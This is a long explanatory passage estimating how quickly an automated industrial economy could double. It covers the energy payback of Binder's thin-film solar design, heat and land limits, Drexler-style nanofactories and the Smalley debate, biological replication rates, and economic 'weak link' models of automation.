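Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the process. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, which measures how much useful work a chemical change requires or releases. For most materials, the minimum is a few to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of steel takes 13 MJ, compared with a minimum of 6.6 MJ, and making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76 MJ, compared with a minimum of 29 MJ. The real gap for aluminium is smaller, because the 76 MJ includes the fuel burned to generate the smelter's electricity. The best plants for both metals already use no more than about twice the minimum. Reducing that further usually requires extra equipment, such as heat exchangers, which also takes energy to build.

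Copper's minimum energy is below zero, because oxidising the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than freeing the copper takes. But miners have to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, so producing copper still takes about 37 MJ per kilogram.

Since the energy per kilogram can't fall very far, the best way to shorten the payback time is to use fewer kilograms. Today's solar module weighs 11.6 kilograms per square metre, and two-thirds of that is glass, according to Philipps and Warmuth. Much of this weight protects the cells for decades, but a fast-growing economy would not need them to last that long.

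### A power system designed to be copied quickly

Binder, with help from the AI model Claude, designed a complete solar power system around this idea. He allows for decades of engineering progress but no nanotechnology.

The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 0.1 kilograms per square metre, less than a hundredth as much as today's modules. Machines would roll it out over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared. These layers take little energy to make. Most of the energy goes into the plastic and the thin coatings of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture. A square metre takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site, so it would take 1.2 days to generate the energy used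 to make the film alone.

Copper cables carry the current to the middle of each one-hectare field, where a converter raises the voltage for transmission. Today's best converters use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles this fast. Binder uses ordinary silicon instead, which requires a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy.

Transmission lines are aluminium conductors on steel towers. For a given loss, a higher voltage allows much thinner conductors but needs taller towers, and building the line takes the least energy at around 500,000 volts on each conductor. Without batteries, the line has to carry the whole day's energy in the hours around noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

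Binder chooses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again. These batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy they take in, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion, so the system needs extra panels. But lithium-ion batteries contain about ten times as much material for the same storage, and iron ore is almost free.

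For a system that sends power 1,000 kilometres, the payback time is 10.4 days. The cables, converters and transmission line account for 6.6 days of this, the batteries for 2.0 and the panels for 1.8. If manufacturers could make every material with the theoretical minimum of energy, the total would be 3.4 days. Distance affects the payback time more than the panels do. A system with batteries would have a payback time of 4.3 days if it used its power on the spot, but 28 days if it sent the power 3,000 kilometres. The shorter payback time for power used on the spot is one reason why molecular machines might grow faster.

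### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy to smelt the aluminium but not the energy to build the smelter. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, nearly all factories are only a few weeks old, so the energy used to build each one is spread over little output.

Binder estimates how long each plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. A one-year smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build, and its yearly output of aluminium embodies about 62 terajoules, so the cell breaks even after 16 days. At a growth rate of g per day, a plant that breaks even after b days raises the energy cost of its step by a factor of 1 + b × g. Smelting accounts for 3.0 of the 10.4 days, so its plant adds about 46 × g days. Adding all 36 processes gives a total payback of

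10.4 + 154 × g days

The growth rate can be at most 1 divided by the payback, so

1 = 10.4g + 154g²

Solving for g gives about 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Without the factories, the doubling time would be seven days. Binder then allows for the time needed to process materials and build the plants, which raises the doubling time to 16 days. The table gives his results for four designs.

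| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling time with factories | With construction and processing lags as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on the spot, batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

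Transport between plants adds more delay, but Binder finds that the power system could still double in roughly ten days to a month even if transport took twelve days on every link in the supply chain.

### How well the estimate holds up

Claude estimated the size of every plant and how long it would take to build. Most are one to six times lighter than their present-day equivalents, but trucks and other vehicles that deliver materials are 19 times lighter. When Binder uses today's heavier factories instead, the doubling time rises from 13 days to 32.

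The assumed construction times are bolder. Most plants in this design take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest take up to five, while Tesla needed 168 days to build its Shanghai car factory. If every plant took 168 days, Binder's formula would give a doubling time of about a month. If factories were also as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be roughly two months.

Nobody has built the film yet. Philipps and Warmuth list a laboratory record of 26.9 per cent efficiency for single perovskite cells, and Binder cites 28 per cent for two perovskite layers together. His assumption of 25 per cent for mass-produced film is close to the best results researchers have achieved with small cells. Perovskite also needs protection from moisture, and a thin film on open ground would have to survive a year of wind, grit and heat. The battery is no more certain, because engineers have run one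 of its catalysts for only hundreds of the 8,760 hours in a year.

While growth is fast, shorter equipment lifetimes would slow it only a little. If the power system lasted only 30 days and the factories lasted longer, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to about 16. Short lifetimes would matter more if other industries held the economy to a slower pace. A power system that took 10 days to generate the energy needed to build it, and lasted 30 days, would use a third of its output to replace itself.

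Some materials would run short. The table uses Binder's figures for the design's needs and for known reserves, the deposits that miners can profitably extract today.

| Element | Needed for 1,000 terawatts | Known reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 million tonnes | At most 0.19 million | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 91 million tonnes | 6.3 million | 70 terawatts |
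| Tin | 12 million tonnes | 6.0 million | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 259 million tonnes | 140 million | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 884 million tonnes | 980 million | 1,100 terawatts |

Caesium and iodine, which are both in the perovskite, would run short when the power supply was little more than three times the 20 or so terawatts the world uses now. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. He writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land, but his own numbers suggest this would happen at less than a fifth of that size, and other industries need copper too. Aluminium could replace much of it.

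None of these problems makes a payback of months look unrealistic, and that may be enough. A rough interpolation between Binder's cases suggests that with a solar payback of two to three months, an electrified economy could grow as fast as the fossil-fuelled one. The design's payback could therefore be six or more times the estimate and still avoid most of the slowdown from giving up fossil fuels.

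But the two-week doubling time is a limit only for the energy sector. Even if energy were free and all other machinery stayed as it is today, the whole economy would still take about five and a half months to double. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with a faster power system, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

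### Why not nuclear power or fossil fuels

Binder estimates that nuclear and fossil power could also have payback times of days to weeks at their physical limits. He rejects them because nuclear plants take too long to build and fossil fuels would cause vast carbon dioxide emissions well before they ran out.

Fuel supply is a further problem for both. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates the world's coal, oil and gas resources at about 640,000 exajoules, enough for a thousand years at today's rate of 633 exajoules a year. This estimate is generous, since it includes four times as much oil as Binder considers recoverable. If energy use grew at a continuous rate of 1.15 per year, roughly tripling annually, these fuels would run out in about six years. The paper puts uranium at 5,620 exajoules with today's reactors, less than nine years of present world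 energy use. Breeder reactors get far more energy from each tonne and would make the uranium last considerably longer. Fusion could use the enormous supply of deuterium in seawater, but Binder considers fusion speculative and expects the plants to be slow to build.

Fossil fuels could still power the first few doublings, including the factories that make the first solar film. At a growth rate of 1.15 per year, three doublings take less than two years, so an economy could start on the fuels it already burns and switch to solar as the film became available.

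### How large the energy supply could become

Energy payback time limits how fast the power system can grow. Land, sunlight and heat limit how big it can get, so a shorter payback time only means reaching those limits sooner.

At 40 watts per square metre, supplying the 20 terawatts the world uses today would take about 500,000 square kilometres of solar film, roughly the area of Spain. Covering all land with film would supply about 6,000 terawatts if every place were as sunny as Binder's site, but it would leave no room for farms or forests. The table shows how close several limits are.

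| Limit | Power | Doublings from today | At one doubling a year | At one every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film on a tenth of all land | 600 terawatts | 5 | 5 years | 11 weeks |
| Waste heat equal to today's greenhouse effect from human activity | 1,400 terawatts | 6 | 6 years | 14 weeks |
| Film on all land | 6,000 terawatts | 8 | 8 years | 4 months |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 170,000 terawatts | 13 | 13 years | 7 months |

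The last row comes from Nachtrieb and Smith, who assume that AI could make energy use grow by 15 per cent a year. At that rate, energy use would reach this limit in about 60 years. They also calculate that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water after about 14 more doublings of energy use, but heat would become a serious problem long before that.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while greenhouse gases from human activity trap 2.7 watts. Six doublings of nuclear or fossil energy would raise waste heat to about the same level. In their simple climate model, another 2.7 watts per square metre would warm the planet by about 0.8°C, and 6,000 terawatts of heat would warm it by about 3.5°C. Detailed simulations they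 used as a check gave somewhat more warming for the same heat.

Solar power uses sunlight that was already arriving, but panels add heat because they reflect less of it than most of the surfaces they cover. Balbi and Lingam show that the extra heat depends on the size of this difference. If solar film reflects 10 per cent of sunlight and the surface beneath it reflects 30 per cent, the film would absorb an extra 40 watts per square metre at Binder's sunny site, about as much as it delivers as electricity. A nuclear plant turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so it releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Solar film would therefore warm the planet about a third as much as a nuclear plant for the same electricity, with less warming where it replaced dark forest and more where it covered bright desert.

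On these assumptions, film on all land would add about 12 watts per square metre across the whole planet, more than four times today's greenhouse effect from human activity. Heat would probably limit solar power before land ran out, unless builders made other surfaces more reflective. To grow beyond these limits, an economy would have to collect sunlight in space and use most of the energy there. The amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth would have to double about 31 times to equal the Sun's total output.

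## Third stage: nanotechnology and the fastest possible replication

Even with cheap energy, a machine the size of a lathe takes time to move its parts and cut its metal. Davidson and Hadshar expect automated factories to reach a limit of this kind eventually. Industry could then keep speeding up by making the machines themselves smaller. The end point would be nanotechnology, with machines not much bigger than molecules. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, the width of a few atoms.)

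### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

Suppose a cutting tool moves at 10 centimetres a second and has to travel 50 centimetres to shape a part, which takes five seconds. In a machine one-fifth as long, wide and high, a tool moving at the same speed travels 10 centimetres and takes one second. The small machine therefore makes five parts in the time the large one makes one. Each small part weighs 1/125 as much as a large one, but the small machine also weighs 1/125 as much as the large machine, so it produces five times as much per second for its weight.

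*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that, by this rule, the time a machine takes to copy itself is proportional to its length. A machine with a thousandth of the mass is a tenth as long and copies itself ten times as fast. In a 2003 debate quoted in the book, the engineer K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, extended the rule to moving parts a million times smaller. He said they would operate a million times as often and that a factory's output per kilogram would rise by the same factor.

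Small machines also have more surface for their weight. A cube one metre wide has six square metres of surface. If it is cut into cubes 20 centimetres wide, the same material has 30 square metres. Davidson and Hadshar point out that this lets small things absorb more material per kilogram. A bacterium can take in all its food through its outer surface, whereas a rat needs a gut and blood vessels.

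The rule assumes that tools move at the same speed whatever their size, but the molecular machines in living cells move far more slowly than large tools. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a book about superhuman AI. Each step is about 8 nanometres long, so kinesin covers less than two thousandths of a millimetre a second. A robot arm can easily move half a million times as fast. Drexler's millionfold gain would therefore require machines that work very differently from proteins.

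### A machine shop shrunk fivefold

The engineer Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, applies the rule to a machine shop. He takes the weight and price of ordinary machine tools, assumes they are mostly steel, and treats the price beyond the cost of the steel as the cost of labour. On that basis, one machinist would need about a year to build a second shop. A professional machinist he asked gave a similar figure.

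Shrinking the shop to one-fifth scale cuts the time from a year to a fifth of a year. Robots that never rest cut it by another factor of four, but Feynman then doubles it because they would be clumsier than a person. The result is a tenth of a year (1/5 × 1/4 × 2), or about five weeks. He gave the same estimate in a comment on the third post of Binder's series.

A 6,250-kilogram shop would shrink to a 50-kilogram box one metre wide. The full-sized automated shop would double in about 26 weeks, so one shop would become four in a year, weighing 25 tonnes in total. In the same year, one box would become about a thousand, weighing 50 tonnes in total. After two years there would be about 50,000 tonnes of boxes and 100 tonnes of full-sized shops. Since small boxes could build bigger ones, Feynman argues that it is best to do nearly all the copying at the smallest practical size and scale up only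 at the end.

However, the box cannot copy itself from raw materials. It needs a 60-kilogram package that includes steel castings and about a kilogram of everything that is not steel or lubricant, such as electronics, grinding wheels and insulation. Feynman imagines a billion boxes after three years, which would require a billion of these one-kilogram packs, made by factories that also double their output every five weeks. One reader thought Feynman had badly underestimated how much of the total effort those packs take. Another described a company that had tried for more than a decade to fully automate its machining. Its robotic cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but still needed people.

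Even a box that worked perfectly would speed up only one part of industry. In Binder's figures, full-sized machine tool makers can already replace their own machine tools in 29 days, yet the whole economy takes seven months to double. Five weeks is a reasonable guess for a small machine shop whose suppliers can keep up, but not for an economy.

### What does not shrink well

Furnaces get worse as they shrink, because a small body of hot metal has more surface relative to its volume and cools faster. Feynman lists ovens as an exception to his rule, along with electric motors, which have to take up a larger share of a smaller machine. He guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre of metal at a time. A mill that made five batches a day could supply 15,000 boxes, so the smallest complete system would be more like a town than a single box.

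Precision also becomes a problem below a certain size. Freitas and Merkle recount that the physicist Richard Feynman proposed reaching the nanoscale with a remotely operated machine shop that builds a copy of itself at a quarter of its size. That copy would build another at a quarter of its own size, and so on. Shrinking a one-metre shop to 100 nanometres would take about 12 rounds.

Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 9)* warns that the required tolerances would reach the size of an atom not much more than halfway to nanotechnology. For example, if parts have to fit to within a thousandth of their width, a part 200 nanometres wide allows an error of 0.2 nanometres, or about the width of one atom. Tools can't remove a fraction of an atom, so the builder of any smaller part has to choose where each atom goes.

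### How Drexler's molecular factory would work

Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that designed proteins could form machinery that holds reactive molecules in the right place. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a more advanced system of stiff, diamond-like machines that work in a vacuum.

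The positioning mechanism is a thick, stubby robot arm made of about four million atoms. It carries a tool with a few atoms loosely attached to its tip. The arm presses the tip against the workpiece, the atoms bond to it, and the arm fetches a fresh tool. The arm has to be stiff because heat makes everything at this scale vibrate, and a floppy arm would put atoms in the wrong place. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's claims, including positioning to within about 0.1 nanometres and more than a million operations per second for each device.

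Freitas and Merkle describe the factory built around such devices:

1. Small organic molecules enter in a liquid, and the machinery sorts them and turns them the right way round.
2. Fixed mills, which repeat one operation very fast, join them into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre wide.
3. Robot arms join the blocks into larger blocks, and bigger and slower arms join those, until after ten stages the factory delivers a product about 20 centimetres wide.

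The factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of products in about an hour. If it could make all its own components, it could copy itself in about an hour. *Nanosystems* also claims, more cautiously, that production systems in general could double their capital in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours.

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* calculates that one device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram. To make a kilogram an hour, a factory would need about 14 million billion such devices. If each contained four million atoms, together they would weigh only about a gram, leaving nearly all of the factory's weight for frames, mills and larger arms. So the design's numbers are at least consistent with each other.

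The hour covers only the last part of production, because the organic molecules have to be supplied. Getting each kilogram of carbon from the air would require filtering about 5,000 cubic metres of air. Full closure is also as strict a condition here as it was for NASA's lunar factory, and Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler wrote that his assemblers could not build everything.

The design also depends on very low error rates. Drexler's simplest assembler has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms in a cube 100 nanometres wide, and Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At that error rate, with one operation per atom, about 18 per cent of the copies would contain a mistake. For mature systems, Drexler expected one error in a million billion operations.

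### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work. One of his objections became known as "fat fingers". He said a machine would have to control around ten atoms at once in a tiny space to steer a chemical reaction, and fingers made of atoms would not fit. Drexler replied that a machine does not need to hold that many atoms. Rintamaki puts the number at about three and gives the example of a microscope tip with one carbon monoxide molecule on its end.

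Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the finger moving it and not come off. Drexler answered with experiments in which researchers had moved single atoms. In 1990, for example, IBM researchers had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. That was an easy case, because xenon barely bonds to anything. A Japanese group did something harder in 2003, using a microscope tip at about −195°C to pick up single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put others down. Silicon bonds strongly, so stickiness can't be a general barrier. But a factory would need many different reactions, and each could fail for different reasons.

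In a final exchange in 2003, Smalley argued that precise control of chemistry requires something like an enzyme. Enzymes work in water, he said, and chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, because machinery in a vacuum would bring the molecules together. This was the most important disagreement, since the answer determines whether molecular machines could make the materials industry uses. Only experiments can settle it, and each reaction has to be tested separately.

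Drexler and Smalley also argued about public fear. Drexler's popular 1986 book had described "grey goo", runaway replicators that consume the Earth, and Smalley accused him of scaring children. Rintamaki believes that Drexler won the technical argument but lost the funding. US government money went almost entirely to the chemistry that Smalley favoured, and many scientists dismissed Drexler's programme as pseudoscience. Few people have tried it, so the slow progress since then is weak evidence against it.

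In 2006, a committee of the US National Academies considered Drexler's ideas as part of a review of federal nanotechnology research. It concluded that researchers could calculate the speed, error rates and efficiency of the systems he proposed in theory, but could not reliably predict what anyone would achieve. It did not declare the ideas impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could back up the theory with experimental demonstrations. The one-hour replication time is a theoretical estimate of this kind, and no measurement supports it.

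### What laboratories have built

No general-purpose molecular assembler exists. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler, divides the path to one into five steps: using mechanical force to place atoms, building a three-dimensional structure that way, making motors, making assemblers, and making an object large enough to see. Researchers have clearly managed only the first. They can also arrange atoms on a flat surface well enough to store a kilobyte of rewritable data. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a minimal set of tools for building diamond, but by 2024 nobody had published a direct experimental follow-up.

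Chemists and biologists have made more progress with softer machines that work in liquids:

- In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins amino acids in order. It added three units and took about 12 hours over each. A ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells, can join about 20 a second.
- In 2018, a group in Munich swung a 25-nanometre arm made of DNA with electric fields, which moved it within milliseconds.
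- In 2023, researchers at New York University and their colleagues reported a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that grips parts, lines them up for welding with ultraviolet light and can make copies of itself. It needs ready-made DNA parts, and the researchers drive each cycle by changing the temperature and the light.
- In 2016, the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with only 473 genes that doubles in about three hours. The team made its genome chemically but had to put it into an existing cell.

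Of these, only the bacterium builds its own parts from simple nutrients, and it can do so because it inherited a working cell. The DNA robot, like von Neumann's machine, assembles copies from ready-made parts around it. None of them can build the stiff structures that Drexler's factory requires.

### How fast living things double

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest rate at which machines could replicate. The table also includes algae, which Binder discusses, and shows what each organism must find ready-made in its environment.

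| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | Hours | Dissolved nutrients |
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | About 2 hours | Light, water, carbon dioxide and minerals |
| Fruit flies | Days | Food made by other organisms |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Food made by other organisms |

A female fruit fly can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and an egg becomes an adult in seven days. If a pair produces 200 offspring and all of them survive, two flies become 202 in about eight days, which means doubling every 1.2 days. Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to animals than to bacteria because animals have brains and so might be able to carry out complicated instructions. They use rats as a more cautious comparison because flies are weak and have very simple brains.

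Such replicators would have to do more than multiply to be useful. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that they might breed until a signal made them switch to building more complex machines, or that AI might direct them. Both acknowledge that nobody can program a fruit fly like a computer.

Flies and rats also fall short of closure, because they eat complex molecules that plants, yeast or other animals have already assembled, much as Feynman's box depends on castings and electronics. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they start from light, air and minerals. But an alga doubles in two hours only while the culture is thin enough for every cell to get plenty of light. Algae also cannot generate electricity, hold a stable shape at large sizes or send energy over long distances, as Binder points out, and no organism smelts steel or makes computer chips.

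Davidson and Hadshar call days or weeks a reasonable "upper bound" on how fast robots could double. One reader thought they had this backwards. The reader argued that evolution has no reason to find the fastest possible replicator, so biology doesn't limit how fast robots can replicate, just as the cheetah doesn't limit how fast vehicles can go. On this view, biology shows that a speed is possible, and superhuman engineers could probably exceed it.

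The reader's logic is right, since an animal also has to escape predators, fight disease and find food, and a machine in a protected factory would not. But we know machines can outrun cheetahs because engineers have built cars, and nobody has yet built a machine that reproduces from raw materials at any speed. Organisms are good evidence that matter can copy itself in hours or days, but poor evidence that something able to rebuild an industrial economy could copy itself that fast, because rebuilding an economy is much harder than making another fly.

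### Engineered organisms as an intermediate route

Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note proposed using biology directly. Fly-like creatures would multiply every one to three days, then merge and transform into large animals, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. These "biorobots" would do the physical work of building ordinary mines and factories. The plan needs the small creatures because large animals breed far too slowly.

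At one doubling every two days, a kilogram of such creatures would become a billion tonnes in 80 days. Feeding them would take a large share of a year's harvest, because the world's farms produce roughly ten billion tonnes of crops a year and animals turn only part of what they eat into body weight. Nobody knows how to make flies merge into a larger animal. In a discussion of the idea, one objection was that some faults in engineered organisms appear only after weeks or months. The reply was that accurate simulations could find such faults faster than physical experiments, but biologists do not yet have simulations that good.

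*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* makes the more modest claim that hybrids of living things and large machines could grow very quickly, though perhaps not in days, even if molecular assemblers are impossible. This is easier to believe because each part could do what it does best. For instance, plastic sheets account for about half the energy needed to make Binder's solar film. Engineered microbes might produce the plastic while ordinary machines made the metal parts and laid the film. The microbes would speed up only the plastic production, so the rest of the industrial network would still limit how fast the whole system could grow.

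### Why molecular machines still need a power supply

Limits on storing and transmitting energy would still apply to nanotechnology. Binder points out that a battery can store only as much energy as its chemical bonds can hold, and that a cable needs a certain amount of metal to carry a given current, however precise its construction. An economy of molecular machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double.

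They could grow faster if they used power where they collected it. The thickness of the solar panels would then be the main limit, and Binder cannot rule out doubling in several days on energy grounds alone. His solar film takes 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make it, so it could not double in less than about 20 hours, even if all its power went into making more film and the factories took no energy to build.

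Drexler's factory would face this limit too. Suppose a kilogram of product takes 20 megajoules to make, which is typical of the theoretical minimum for many materials. A factory that makes a kilogram an hour then uses 5.6 kilowatts, which would take about 140 square metres of film weighing 14 kilograms. The factory would have to make 14 kilograms of film for every kilogram of itself, so copying the whole system would take at least 15 hours. A replication time of one hour is possible only while there are few enough factories to run on a power supply they didn't have to build.

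### Whether AI could skip the robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar put nanotechnology last, but they say AI might develop it before robot factories have multiplied. Some of their readers think this is the most likely outcome. One asked why a superintelligence would bother with clunky humanoids. Another suspected that a superintelligence would need only one laboratory and a few days, in which case the speed of robot factories would hardly matter.

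If AI could develop a working assembler within, say, three years, nanotechnology would arrive before robot factories had doubled the economy once. Even Binder's ideal planner needs roughly four to six years for the first doubling of an ordinary automated economy. Going from one assembler to 14 million billion would then take 54 doublings, which is less than two months at one doubling a day.

The hard part is making the first one. An AI could simulate thousands of reactions and reject most of the bad designs, but it would still need experiments to find out how tips wear, where stray molecules land and how often each reaction fails. An experimenter would need about 300 million attempts without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a reaction fails less than once in 100 million attempts. At one attempt a minute, a single microscope would take 570 years. An arm that performed a million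 operations a second could finish in five minutes, but the first such arm would have to be developed with slower tools.

A thousand microscopes working in parallel would cut the 570 years to about seven months. Atom-moving microscopes need extreme cold and very high vacuum, so a thousand would be a large order for today's manufacturers. Davidson and Hadshar note that progress in some technologies may not speed up until an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for experiments. An early robot industry could supply the microscopes, so the second stage would help bring about the third. An AI might also find a method that tolerates more errors, or one that detects and repairs them during assembly.

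Drexler's original route through proteins needs much less new equipment. Companies already make DNA to order, and bacteria or cell extracts can use it to make proteins within days. If each round of design and testing took two weeks, an AI could complete 26 rounds a year, with thousands of designs in each. This approach would suit enzymes, new materials and perhaps simple molecular assembly lines. But protein machines are soft and mostly work in water, so the AI would still have to use them to build stiffer machines, which nobody has demonstrated.

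Robot factories look like the safer assumption for the first few years because they only have to copy equipment that already works. Nanotechnology could overtake them if superhuman AI needs far fewer experiments than human researchers do.

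## Economic and political reasons it could be slower

Yearly doubling would require machines to do every job in production and people to keep choosing to build more machines. Economists who expect slower growth mostly doubt that machines will take over every job soon. Whether people would keep building more is largely a political question.

### Whether a few human tasks could hold back the rest

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which output depends on many tasks, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. A car company with a million engines and ten gearboxes can sell only ten cars. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links". The idea goes back to economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth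 effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is 0, production needs the tasks in fixed proportions, like engines and gearboxes. If it is 1 or more, no task is essential, and unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by a factor of

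(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Cognitive labour is about a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by about 19 per cent. Conversable Economist reports that Jones also reached 19 per cent in a later article, but with cognitive labour as half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19 per cent if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to the model.

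To estimate how fast machines had been taking over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each part of the economy and the share of them that machines did each year. It estimated that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In a simulation where automation continues in the same way, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than with steady growth, and growth reaches just 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In a faster simulation, machines everywhere improve at the pace seen in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential task.

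Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. They estimate that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Their results have also changed between drafts. The January 2026 version, which set σ at 0.5, gave a gain by 2060 of 19 per cent instead of 13.

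### Why twentyfold growth and weak links are compatible

Jones and Tonetti's formula seems to contradict Binder's argument that production could grow 20-fold while people still did one task in 20. The formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain (20^0.43) if machines did 95 per cent of the work for free.

The two results differ because the formula treats the replaced workers as idle, while Binder assumes they move to the remaining task, so 20 times as many people do it. His figure holds even when σ is 0, the strictest case. If σ is 0.3 and machines are unlimited, moving all the workers to that task would raise output about 72-fold.

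Jones and Tonetti's full simulation also moves workers to the remaining tasks, so a low ceiling can't explain its slow growth. Growth is slow mainly because machines take over tasks so gradually. At the historical pace, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by about 1.7 per cent a year, so it would take nearly 80 years to fall from 19 per cent to 5 per cent. In their equations, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 only doubles what automation contributes to growth. AI that could learn most jobs within a few years would speed up automation by far more than a factor of two.

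The next table extends Binder's argument to other shares. It assumes that output doubles every year and that anyone can learn the remaining work.

| Share of tasks that still need people | Growth before workers run short | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 2× | 1 year |
| One in 5 | 5× | 2.3 years |
| One in 20 | 20× | 4.3 years |
| One in 100 | 100× | 6.6 years |

Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. At one doubling a year, they would have only about four years, and the remaining tasks would be the ones they had so far failed to automate. If they still couldn't automate them, growth would slow to the pace at which people got better at those tasks.

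### Which tasks matter

The answer also depends on which parts of the economy the remaining tasks are in. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. A shortage of kindergarten teachers does not stop a factory from making turbines. Binder is right that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast machines can multiply. Whether AI can replace these workers matters in Jones and Tonetti's model because every task in it contributes to a single total, GDP.

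Tasks that are hard to automate could slow machine production itself. A builder can avoid rewiring old buildings by putting up new ones with prefabricated cables, but someone still has to buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and repair the machines. Repair looks like the most serious of these, because every kind of factory needs it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people will remain necessary however much computing power is available.

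Critics of Jones and Tonetti doubt that such tasks would last long. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that new ideas in their model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. He adds that the model has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models something close to his first point. Firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, and machines eventually take over every task, even when the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. But this result doesn't include a timescale, and a few decades would make a great difference to the speed of an industrial explosion.

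Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, after which the weak links would be things like energy instead of people. He thinks software no longer holds robots back much and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary. The evidence on reliability and touch doesn't support this much optimism. Most of the disagreement, though, is about when robots will be able to replace human labour. If they could do all the work in machine production by 2030, Jones and Tonetti's historical trend would no longer be a useful guide to it.

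### Why GDP could grow slowly while factories multiply

Physical output could double every year while GDP grows more slowly. GDP weights each product by its price, so a product that becomes very cheap soon adds little to GDP, however much of it is made.

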